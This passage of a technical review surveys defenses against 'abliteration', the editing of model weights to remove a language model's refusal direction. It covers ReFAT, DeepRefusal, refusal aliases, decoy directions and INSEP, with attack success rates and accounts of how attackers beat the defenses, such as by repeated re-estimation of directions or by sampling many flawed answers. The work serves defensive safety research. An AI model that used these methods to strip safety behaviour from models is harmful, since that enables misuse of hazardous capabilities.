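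The model may stop refusing even if a signal survives the edit. The leftovers (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) are opposites, so any weighted sum of the coordinates that is positive for one is negative for the other. The model can keep refusing both groups only if later layers respond to each leftover separately. Two MLP neurons could do this, one active when the first coordinate exceeds 0.3 and one when the second does.

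The direction of refusal can also vary between tokens or layers. If refusal lies along e₁ at the end of the prompt and along e₂ a few words into the answer, an edit based on the end of the prompt removes only e₁. None of these arrangements is a complete defense, because an edit that removed both directions would leave no refusal signal.

### Backup routes in later layers

In ablation studies, later layers can partly compensate when researchers disable one component of a model. Young mentions this self-repair as a possible reason some models keep refusing, though he did not measure it in the models he edited. After weight orthogonalization, any such compensation must use a direction other than r.

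Suppose a late MLP writes along e₂ only when a request is harmful and the component along e₁ is missing. In the intact model, harmful prompts give (1, 0) because the late MLP doesn't write along e₂, so the measured direction is e₁, with no component along e₂. Once the edit removes e₁, the MLP writes (0, 1) and the model still refuses.

Measuring the direction again on the edited model (re-estimation) would find e₂ in this case, and removing e₂ too would end refusal. In the earlier case, where prompts were split evenly between e₁ and e₂, re-estimation at the same point would give a difference in means of exactly zero, because the leftovers average to (0, 0). A second measurement can therefore help distinguish a backup from refusal that varies between prompts.

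### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of refusals because they suspected that short, formulaic ones concentrate refusal in one direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* later made a similar argument about repeated opening words. Abu Shairah and colleagues paired 4,289 harmful prompts with answers written by GPT-4o. Each answer gave a neutral overview of the topic, followed by an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for it. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture.

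They then measured candidate directions again on each fine-tuned model. Among the directions whose removal left at least 70% of answers coherent, they chose the one that reduced refusal most. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Original, edited | Extended refusal | Extended refusal, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
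| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The edit lowered the refusal rate by 78 to 80 percentage points in the original models and by 3 to 9 in the fine-tuned ones. According to a second judge, Llama Guard 3, the fine-tuned models still had refusal rates of 89% to 95% after the edit.

Both judges labeled answers as safe or unsafe, so the figures may include safe answers that were not refusals. These could be incoherent answers, which made up about 11% of the edited Llama model's output, or answers that stopped after the neutral overview. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not train a comparison model on short refusals to the same prompts, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the longer wording from the effect of training on 4,289 extra refusals.

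Before the edit, fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The study does not report false refusals. The edit did more damage to the fine-tuned models than to the originals. The fine-tuned Llama model lost 4.6 points on MMLU, compared with 0.7 for the original, and the smallest Qwen model's perplexity rose from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the models' other abilities.

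Their only geometric measurement is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activation at the end of the model. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the edit reduced this distance by 37.8% in the original model and by 13.4% in the fine-tuned version. They conclude that refusal had spread over more dimensions. But the difference between two averages is a single vector, and its length doesn't show how many dimensions refusal occupies. The distance would also survive the edit if that vector pointed in a different direction from the one they removed.

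Training may instead have moved refusal to later tokens. An extended refusal opens like a helpful answer, for instance by explaining what email spoofing is. Under Labunets's account, the first word of such a response doesn't particularly favour refusal, and the computation that determines whether the model refuses can happen after the overview. Abu Shairah and colleagues took their candidate directions from tokens in the prompt, so they would have missed a signal that appeared only during the answer.

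### Training with the direction removed

Another approach is to fine-tune a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Write directional ablation as x′ = Px, with P = I − rrᵀ. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x′, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to x as

Pg = g − r(rᵀg)

This has no component along r, so a training step can strengthen refusal only through other directions. The formula doesn't favor using many of them, so training could build one replacement direction s, perpendicular to r. If r and s then occurred together in fixed proportions on every harmful prompt, re-estimation would give a mixture of the two, and removing that single mixture would delete both.

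Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind, called ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They fine-tuned three chat models on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations, and 150 harmless prompts that sound harmful. For about half of the refusal training, they removed the refusal direction from most layers. They recomputed the direction every few steps because the model kept changing.

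Attack success is the share of harmful requests that an attacked model carries out, averaged here over three judge models. Fine-tuning on refusals with ablation during training lowered attack success under directional ablation from 53.3% to 10.4% in Llama 3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. Fine-tuning on the same refusals without ablation lowered it to 50.8% in Llama, 70.0% in Mistral and 44.2% in Gemma. The ablation during training therefore accounts for most of the improvement in Llama and Mistral, but only about a third of it in Gemma.

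The side effects were small in these tests. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Compliance with the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in the XSTest test set fell by four points in Mistral and hardly changed in the other two models.

Yu and colleagues did not report how many dimensions refusal occupied after training, but some example answers hint at how refusal survived. With the direction ablated, the defended Llama model opened in the same playful tone as the undefended one and then refused. Ablating the direction apparently still affected the first words, but something else led to a refusal a sentence later. This would fit a backup route to refusal, but the paper shows only a few such answers.

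### Rebuilding refusal from random gaps

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computed the refusal direction once, from the original chat model, and kept it fixed. During fine-tuning, their method, DeepRefusal, removes it at random places:

x′ = x − QM r(rᵀx)

For each layer, Q is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. M is drawn the same way for each token within a layer. The model has to refuse despite unpredictable gaps in the signal. Some training examples also start the answer with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, so that the model learns to refuse partway through.

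The table gives attack success, in percent, when Xie and colleagues ablated a direction after training. For the "own direction" columns, they re-estimated the direction on the trained model.

| Model | No defense | Ordinary refusal training, own direction | DeepRefusal, original model's direction | DeepRefusal, own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 36.9 |
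| Gemma 7B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In Llama 2, ablating the old direction had no effect, but ablating a new one, re-estimated by difference in means, restored over a third of the harmful compliance. Training had evidently moved part of refusal to the new direction. Re-estimation did not help in the other two models. Their refusal may vary more between prompts, or later layers may compensate, but Xie and colleagues did not measure either. They tried three other ways of constructing a direction on Llama 3, two of them based on refusal cones, and attack success stayed at or below 1.3%.

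The results for ordinary refusal training also partly make up for the missing comparison for extended refusals. Training on more short refusals barely protected these models, so the number of extra examples is unlikely to explain much of Abu Shairah and colleagues' result, although the two datasets differ.

Xie and colleagues varied the ablation probability p in Llama 3 8B and also counted how many harmless prompts the model refused.

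| p | Attack success after re-estimation (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Protection appears abruptly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. The direction is removed only where both random draws come up 1, which is about 9% of the possible places at p = 0.3 and 25% at p = 0.5. When removals are rare, later layers can write the direction back and the model can keep relying on it, which may be why low values of p gave little protection.

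False refusals rise with p. The harmless prompts came from test sets designed to provoke false refusals, and the table does not include the original model, so DeepRefusal's full effect on false refusals isn't clear. A model given ordinary refusal training refused 39.5% of these prompts, more than the DeepRefusal model at p = 0.5. DeepRefusal barely changed MMLU scores in all four models tested, including Mistral 7B. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell by 0.4 to 0.95 points.

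One variant tested by Xie and colleagues conflicts with Yu and colleagues' results. When they recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, attacks succeeded 75.8% of the time after the direction was re-estimated. They found the recomputed direction unstable. If it misses the real refusal signal, the model never has to learn to refuse without that signal. But this variant also complied 76.2% of the time when an attacker supplied the opening of a harmful answer, compared with 0.4% for the standard version, so something other than the choice of direction may have gone wrong in that run.

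### Other teams' tests of ReFAT

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested a ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B. Removing one estimated direction per layer gave an attack success of 4.4%, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. They then repeated the estimation up to eight times, each time with all the earlier directions already removed. The highest attack success was 60%.

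A backup route would produce this result, because each removal could expose another signal that the previous measurement missed. Refusal that differs between layers could also produce it, since removing a direction in early layers changes what later layers compute. The study did not test these explanations against each other.

The 4.4% also overstates the protection. After the first removal, the defended model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.37 to 2.46, so it was producing poor text as well as refusing. When Muhamed and colleagues used an automated search over weight edits instead, the most successful of 200 attempts reached 85.3%, close to the undefended model's 88.7%. The search could adjust the strength of the edit in each layer, which may have let it avoid degrading the text.

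The defended model also complied with only 60.4% of the XSTest prompts, while the original complied with 94.8%. Yu and colleagues reported 97.6% for their own ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B. The checkpoints or the scoring must differ, so it is uncertain how much ReFAT increases false refusals.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained ReFAT on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and re-estimated the refusal direction on each. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the harm score after the difference-in-means edit was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely below the undefended model's 0.80. ReFAT scored below the undefended model in five of the eight cases on a combined measure of safety under five attacks, answer quality and retained knowledge. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues used ReFAT's published default settings, which Yu and colleagues had chosen for other models. A search over settings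 improved most of the methods they tried.

A related method called ART trains the model against removal of the refusal direction at the layer where removal does the most damage. On the same Qwen model, it reduced the harm score to 0.16 for the difference-in-means edit, but only from 0.85 to 0.60 for the automated search. Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that escape rates in ART's own evaluation were still 0.49 to 0.68 against variants of the edit.

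Muhamed and colleagues and Brugere and colleagues each compared ReFAT with their own defenses, which disrupt the measurement of the direction. Neither team tested extended refusals or DeepRefusal, so the strongest results for those two methods still come from the papers that proposed them.

### Safety data in pretraining

The methods above all start from a finished chat model. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, asked whether safety data introduced during pretraining is harder to remove. They used a published series of 1.7-billion-parameter models that differ in which kinds of safety data they include:

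- text filtered to keep only safe material
- unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text
- tags marking harmful content
- dialogues with explicit refusals

Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after a direction was removed from its activations. Before the removal, the model trained on filtered and rewritten text refused harmful prompts most often, but it answered many of them afterwards. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues made refusal more robust to the removal, and the model trained on all four kinds of data changed least.

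Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is also easy to neutralize. But they list no checkpoint trained on refusal dialogues without the filtered and rewritten text, and the checkpoint trained on all three held up fairly well. Their evidence better supports the claim that combining several kinds of data helps.

Their method of finding the direction raises a larger doubt. According to the paper, they subtracted each group's average from its activations and then took the direction of greatest variation. Suppose the harmful activations are (5, 1) and (5, −1) and the harmless ones are (0, 1) and (0, −1). After the subtraction, both groups become (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the direction of greatest variation is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the actual difference in means, (5, 0). If the code works as described, some models may have kept refusing because the procedure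 removed the wrong direction. A Qwen3 model lost no refusal in this study, whereas Muhamed and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 90.7% on an undefended Qwen3 8B.

Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the more robust results to safety signals spread across the model's internal space, but they did not measure how many dimensions refusal occupied in any checkpoint.

Agnihotri and colleagues also had models classify answers as refusals or not. Several models labeled nearly all answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5, a stronger judge, labeled compliant. Their labels differed more from ChatGPT-5's on answers from edited models. The paper concludes that edited models recognize their own refusals poorly, but the comparison it shows uses only unedited models as judges. That comparison is better evidence against using a small model to monitor an edited copy of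 itself.

### Did training add dimensions?

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured this for a different defense. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during fine-tuning and teaches it to behave well anyway. The researchers expected this to spread refusal across more directions. They compared Llama 2 7B Chat with two versions fine-tuned with disturbances, one in the fourth layer and the other in the token embeddings.

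For each version, they subtracted activations on 100 harmless prompts from activations on 100 harmful ones and decomposed the differences into singular components. They then ablated each version's own refusal direction and tested the ablated version on 520 harmful requests. The last column shows the percentage of requests that version still refused.

| Version | Largest component's share | Second component's share | Remaining refusal |
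|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49% | 5% | 20.4 |
| Disturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38.1 |
| Disturbed fourth layer | 54% | 20% | 16.9 |

Disturbing the fourth layer concentrated the differences instead of spreading them out. The largest component's share is one divided by the stable rank, so the stable ranks are about 2.0, 2.3 and 1.9, in table order. Remaining refusal is higher where the stable rank is higher, as the geometric argument predicts, but three versions of one model are too few to establish this relationship. The gap between 20.4 and 16.9 could also be due to chance.

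Removing one direction eliminated most of the layer-trained version's refusal, even though its second component was four times as large as the original model's. Counting large components can therefore overstate how many directions must be removed to eliminate most refusal. The second component may not have been able to produce refusal without the first.

Abbas and colleagues also checked whether training had moved refusal between layers. The same middle layer gave the most effective direction in all three versions, so refusal apparently had not moved. Young cites a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial fine-tuning did move refusal to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional.

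Results for latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B also depend heavily on the attack and the checkpoint. Xie and colleagues reported a 91.0% attack success rate after ablating a refusal direction, while Yu and colleagues reported 45.0% and Muhamed and colleagues 6.8%. The model that Muhamed and colleagues tested complied with only 20.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so much of its apparent robustness may have been a general tendency to refuse.

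## Does hiding the direction protect refusal?

The defenses in the previous section train a model to refuse without its refusal direction. Three methods from August to November 2026 instead interfere with the attacker's measurement of that direction. Refusal may still depend on one direction, but the difference in means no longer points along it, so an attacker who uses it to edit the weights removes the wrong direction.

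Weight edits and activation edits match even when the direction is badly estimated, so the match doesn't affect whether these defenses work. The defenses only test whether the estimate finds the direction that refusal depends on.

They can also protect only a model's first release. If an undefended copy is public, an attacker can simply edit that copy.

### Why moving the direction is not enough

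Muhamed and colleagues tried several simple ways of disguising the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B before settling on decoys. In one, they rotated the outputs of the components that write to the residual stream, so that the refusal signal pointed 60° away from r. For example, if harmful prompts originally gave (1, 0), where the first coordinate is along r, and harmless ones gave (0, 0), harmful prompts would now give (0.5, 0.87). The rotated signal is still a single direction, so an attacker can find it by recomputing the difference in means. Attacks that re-estimated the direction this way succeeded 68% of the time, compared with about 80% for the undefended model.

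Another edit made the weights that write along r also write a proportional decoy. Suppose each unit along r comes with 10 units along a perpendicular direction, so that harmful prompts give (1, 10). The measured direction is then about (0.10, 0.995), which is nearly perpendicular to r. Removing the component along it still turns (1, 10) into (0, 0), because the signal and the decoy always occur in the same proportion. In the experiment, attacks succeeded 92% of the time, so this edit gave no protection. A third edit pushed harmful activations towards random targets, but they remained linearly separable from harmless ones, and attacks succeeded 86% of the time.

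Muhamed and colleagues also tried to spread refusal over eight random perpendicular directions. This did poorly in early tests, and they checked only whether the model's text was coherent, so there is no attack success rate to compare. One reason to doubt the idea is that an edit can remove directions that always occur together as if they were one, as in the two-direction example in the previous section.

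### Refusal aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal with random vectors, called aliases, and then corrects the readers to compensate. The method starts by recording what the attention and MLP output matrices write on harmful and harmless prompts, and finding the main directions in which those outputs differ. For one such direction r and an alias a, the edited writer is

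W̃ = W + (a − r)rᵀW = (W − r rᵀW) + a rᵀW

The expression in brackets is weight orthogonalization. The last term writes the amount that W wrote along r along the direction a instead. In the worked example from the second section, W wrote 0.6 along r for the input (1, 0), so the edited matrix adds 0.6a instead.

This step alone would weaken refusal, because the readers still respond to r and not to a. Truong therefore changes every later reader from W to W + WM. Truong fits the matrix M to a sample of activations recorded before and after the edits to the writers, so that the reader's outputs on that sample are as close as possible to the originals. The correction is approximate, and it also affects unrelated information in the directions it adjusts.

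For a single matrix that writes to the residual stream, an alias is as easy to find as a rotated direction. But each matrix appears to get its own random aliases, which may explain the protection. Suppose one layer writes refusal along (1, 0) and a later layer writes it along (0, 1). After both layers, harmful prompts give (1, 1). Removing that direction from both layers' weights cancels the refusal signal after the second layer, but leaves (0.5, −0.5) between the two layers, and components that read the stream there can respond to it.

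Truong measured the refusal direction again on the defended models and then applied the weight edit. The table shows a refusal score before and after the edit, and the percentage of correct answers on two ability tests before the edit.

| Model | Score before edit | Score after edit | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 10.03 | 5.69 | 70.2 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, aliases | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
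| Gemma 2 9B, undefended | 7.12 | −16.01 | 56.2 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, aliases | 7.20 | −1.31 | 33.6 | 69.3 |

With the defense, the score after the edit was 2.16 points higher in Llama and 14.70 points higher in Gemma than without it. Truong does not define the score's scale, but the points are not percentages. Comparing how far the edit lowered the score depends less on the scale, and aliases made that drop 45% smaller in Llama and 63% smaller in Gemma. Gemma's score was still negative after the edit, which Truong takes as a sign that the edit partly succeeded. The defense also lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by more than 22 points.

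Brugere and colleagues tested aliases on seven other models and found that some of the apparent safety came from broken text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, aliases lowered the harm score after the difference-in-means edit from 0.80 to 0.04, but only 54% of the defended model's answers were coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, only 17% of answers addressed the question. Llama 3.2 1B kept producing coherent text, but its harm score fell only from 0.45 to 0.30. These runs used default settings, and a search over settings gave a much better balance of safety and quality in Qwen.

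### Decoy directions

A decoy can work if it does not accompany the refusal signal in a fixed proportion. Muhamed and colleagues build theirs from a few MLP neurons that originally contributed little to the stream. Each of these neurons measures the component a of its normalized input along r, and writes

s β a² σ(βa) u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to r, while s and β set the strength. The logistic function σ is near 0 for large negative inputs and near 1 for large positive ones. The neuron writes almost nothing when a is negative. When a is large and positive, tripling a makes the decoy nine times as large. Harmful prompts therefore produce a large shift along u, which dominates the difference in means.

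A simplified case shows how this can defeat an attacker who measures a separate direction in every layer, as Muhamed and colleagues' attacker does. Suppose a decoy neuron in an early layer writes (0, 10) on harmful prompts, and a later layer writes the refusal signal (1, 0). The attacker measures (0, 1) after the early layer and about (0.10, 0.995) after the later one. Ablating the first direction removes the decoy, so only the refusal signal is in the stream after the later layer. Ablating the second direction then leaves (0.99, −0.10), which is nearly all of the signal, because the attacker measured that direction while the decoy was still present.

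Muhamed and colleagues also prove a bound on how closely the measured direction can match refusal. For one direction and one decoy, it is

|cosine with refusal| ≤ refusal signal / (decoy − everything else)

where all three terms are sizes within the measured difference, and the decoy is larger than everything else. In the example, the bound is 1/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.11, and the actual cosine is about 0.10. But the proportional decoy that failed satisfies the same bound. A small cosine shows that the attacker measured a direction unlike r, not that refusal survives its removal.

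The choice of u also matters. With random perpendicular decoys in Llama 3 8B, attacks still succeeded 72.3% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues got much better results by simulating the attack and adjusting the decoys so that ablation changed the model's output as little as possible. They kept all the original weights frozen, and one run took about two minutes on a single processor. The table gives results for six model families, averaged over four versions of the attack and three judges. The last two columns show the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered fully.

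| Model | Attack success, undefended (%) | Attack success, decoys (%) | Harmless answered, undefended | Harmless answered, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1 | 1.8 | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9 | 5.0 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 | 8.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 | 2.0 | 96.8 | 90.8 |

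The defended Mistral model's 0.0% may not mean that refusal survived. With no attack, adding decoys lowered the share of harmful prompts that Mistral answered with a refusal phrase from 58% to 18%. Harmful compliance, measured separately, also fell, from 40.6% to 5.7%, so many of the defended model's answers must have been safe without containing a recognizable refusal.

Decoys also helped against the automated search over weight edits, which ReFAT had barely resisted. With decoys, the search's best result on Llama 3 8B fell from 88.7% to 18%. RepBend, a training-based defense, reduced it to 1.3%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many parameters, while a few edited neurons are easier to attack.

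### Measuring again

Muhamed and colleagues also tested a version of the decoys whose neurons respond to eight slightly different directions, using the same repeated re-estimation they had used on ReFAT. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, judged by Llama Guard 2, with MT-Bench (the ten-point conversation test) as a measure of remaining quality.

| Directions removed per layer | Attack success, undefended (%) | Attack success, decoys (%) | MT-Bench, undefended | MT-Bench, decoys |
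|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 0 | 7.47 | 7.96 |
| 2 | 64 | 10 | 7.23 | 7.36 |
| 3 | 47 | 28 | 6.79 | 7.09 |
| 5 | 63 | 65 | 6.21 | 6.17 |
| 8 | 59 | 53 | 6.02 | 5.82 |

The attacker's peak of 65% on the defended model is not far below the 73% reached on the undefended one. (The 65% is not comparable with the 18% above, which comes from a different version, attack and set of judges.) The remaining protection is mostly that the attacker ends up with a lower-quality model. At these rates, the defended model scores 6.17 on MT-Bench and the undefended model scores 7.47.

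Attack success on the undefended model also fell to 34% after four removals before rising again. Removing directions evidently changes more than refusal, so the number of removals needed to reach 65% does not measure how many directions refusal uses.

Adding decoys does not always increase protection. If their total Frobenius norm is fixed at B, k equally strong decoys each have strength B/√k, so each of four decoys is half as strong as a single one. A single strong decoy is best against an attacker who removes one direction. The attack success rate against a Llama model with one decoy rose from 4% when the attacker removed one direction to 39% with 16 and 79% with 32. In another test, on a model with one decoy neuron per layer, the success rate was only 5% with 16 directions, so the result depends heavily on the configuration.

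### Inseparability training

Brugere and colleagues' method, INSEP, removes the contrast from which attackers estimate the direction. For harmful and harmless activations projected onto their difference in means, it measures

separability = (difference between the averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the averages differ by 4 and both variances are 1, the separability is 16/2 = 8. If the averages differ by 0.4, it is 0.08. Shrinking all activations would not lower the separability, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor.

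INSEP trains a small adjustment to the attention and MLP output matrices. At each step, an adversary selects the harmful and harmless prompts in a batch that are easiest to tell apart. The method recomputes the difference in means on those prompts and reduces how well that direction separates them. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and helpful answers, and another trains the model to refuse even when its response opens with a phrase such as "Sure, here is".

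In Llama 3.2 1B, this reduced the distance between the two averages at one middle layer to about a tenth of its original value. The AUROC along the difference in means fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is chance level.

Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and five attacks, the defended models had an average harm score of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the undefended models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the defense lowered the harm score from 0.80 to 0.05 under the difference-in-means edit and from 0.85 to 0.17 under the automated search. Nearly all of the defended Qwen's answers were coherent. The clearest side effect was in Phi-4, which refused about 22% of harmless test prompts.

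Hiding the direction provides only part of this protection. When Brugere and colleagues trained Qwen without the separability term and chose prompts at random, the harm score after the difference-in-means edit was 0.43. The refusal training alone therefore accounts for about half of the drop from 0.80 to 0.05.

INSEP also protects best at the last token of the prompt, the position it trains on. In Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who could choose among the last five positions reached a worst-case harm score of 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions lowered this to 0.13. Fine-tuning on harmful data still worked as an attack, and after 100 steps the defended model scored 0.72 and the undefended one 0.73.

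Brugere and colleagues name several attackers they did not test. One would optimize a direction on the defended model instead of taking a difference of averages. Another would estimate refusal nonlinearly and turn the result into a weight edit, which no known attack does. Their attackers' prompts also largely overlapped with the training data, but a check with separate prompts on Llama 3.2 1B gave a harm score of only 0.03. They did not test decoy directions, which came out after their evaluation.

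### Wrong answers instead of refusals

Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* makes the attacked model unreliable instead of protecting refusal. It trains a model under a simulated attack to give fluent answers with one critical element wrong, while other loss terms keep its normal behavior close to the original. In seven of eight models, 51% to 90% of the attacked model's answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that a judge decided would make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defense. But the remaining answers may be correct, and an attacker can compare many samples. With 64 samples per request, combining the most common elements produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested requests in Qwen3 14B, and for considerably more in some other models. An attacker who could check candidate answers could get a correct procedure for 41.7%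 of the requests in Qwen3 14B. The defense does not stop jailbreak prompts, because it leaves the unattacked model's behavior unchanged. A wrong answer to a hazardous request may also be dangerous, and Russinovich leaves the design of reliably safe wrong answers as an open problem.

### Finding a direction and depending on it

The weight edit may fail because refusal depends on several directions, or because the edit removed a direction that refusal never needed. Decoys cause the second problem. The attacker measures the difference in means accurately, but most of that difference comes from the decoys, so more data doesn't help. Raising the number of prompts in each group from 32 to 1,024 left attack success between 6% and 12%.

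INSEP provides an example of the reverse, a direction that is easy to find but that refusal hardly depends on. After training, the best linear classifier still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in Llama 3.2 1B, with an AUROC of 0.999. It can succeed where the difference in means fails because it gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each group. Yet ablating the classifier's direction gave a harm score of only 0.04. In the undefended model, the classifier's direction separated the prompts slightly better than the difference in means did, but ablating it raised the harm score less, to 0.40 compared with 0.54. The classifier's direction already separated the prompts at the first layer, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about rather than the decision to refuse.

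INSEP trains against the difference in means, so a low harm score after re-estimating the direction that way shows mainly that the training worked. It is only limited evidence that refusal no longer depends on a few directions. A stronger test would search for directions by their effect on refusal. Brugere and colleagues left attackers who search this way for later work.

A defender using decoys could also test this more directly by ablating the original refusal direction in the defended model, as Xie and colleagues did for DeepRefusal. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees the original model, and their method leaves most of the original refusal mechanism in place. If ablating the original direction still ended refusal, the decoys would have changed what an attacker can find, but refusal would still depend on the original direction.
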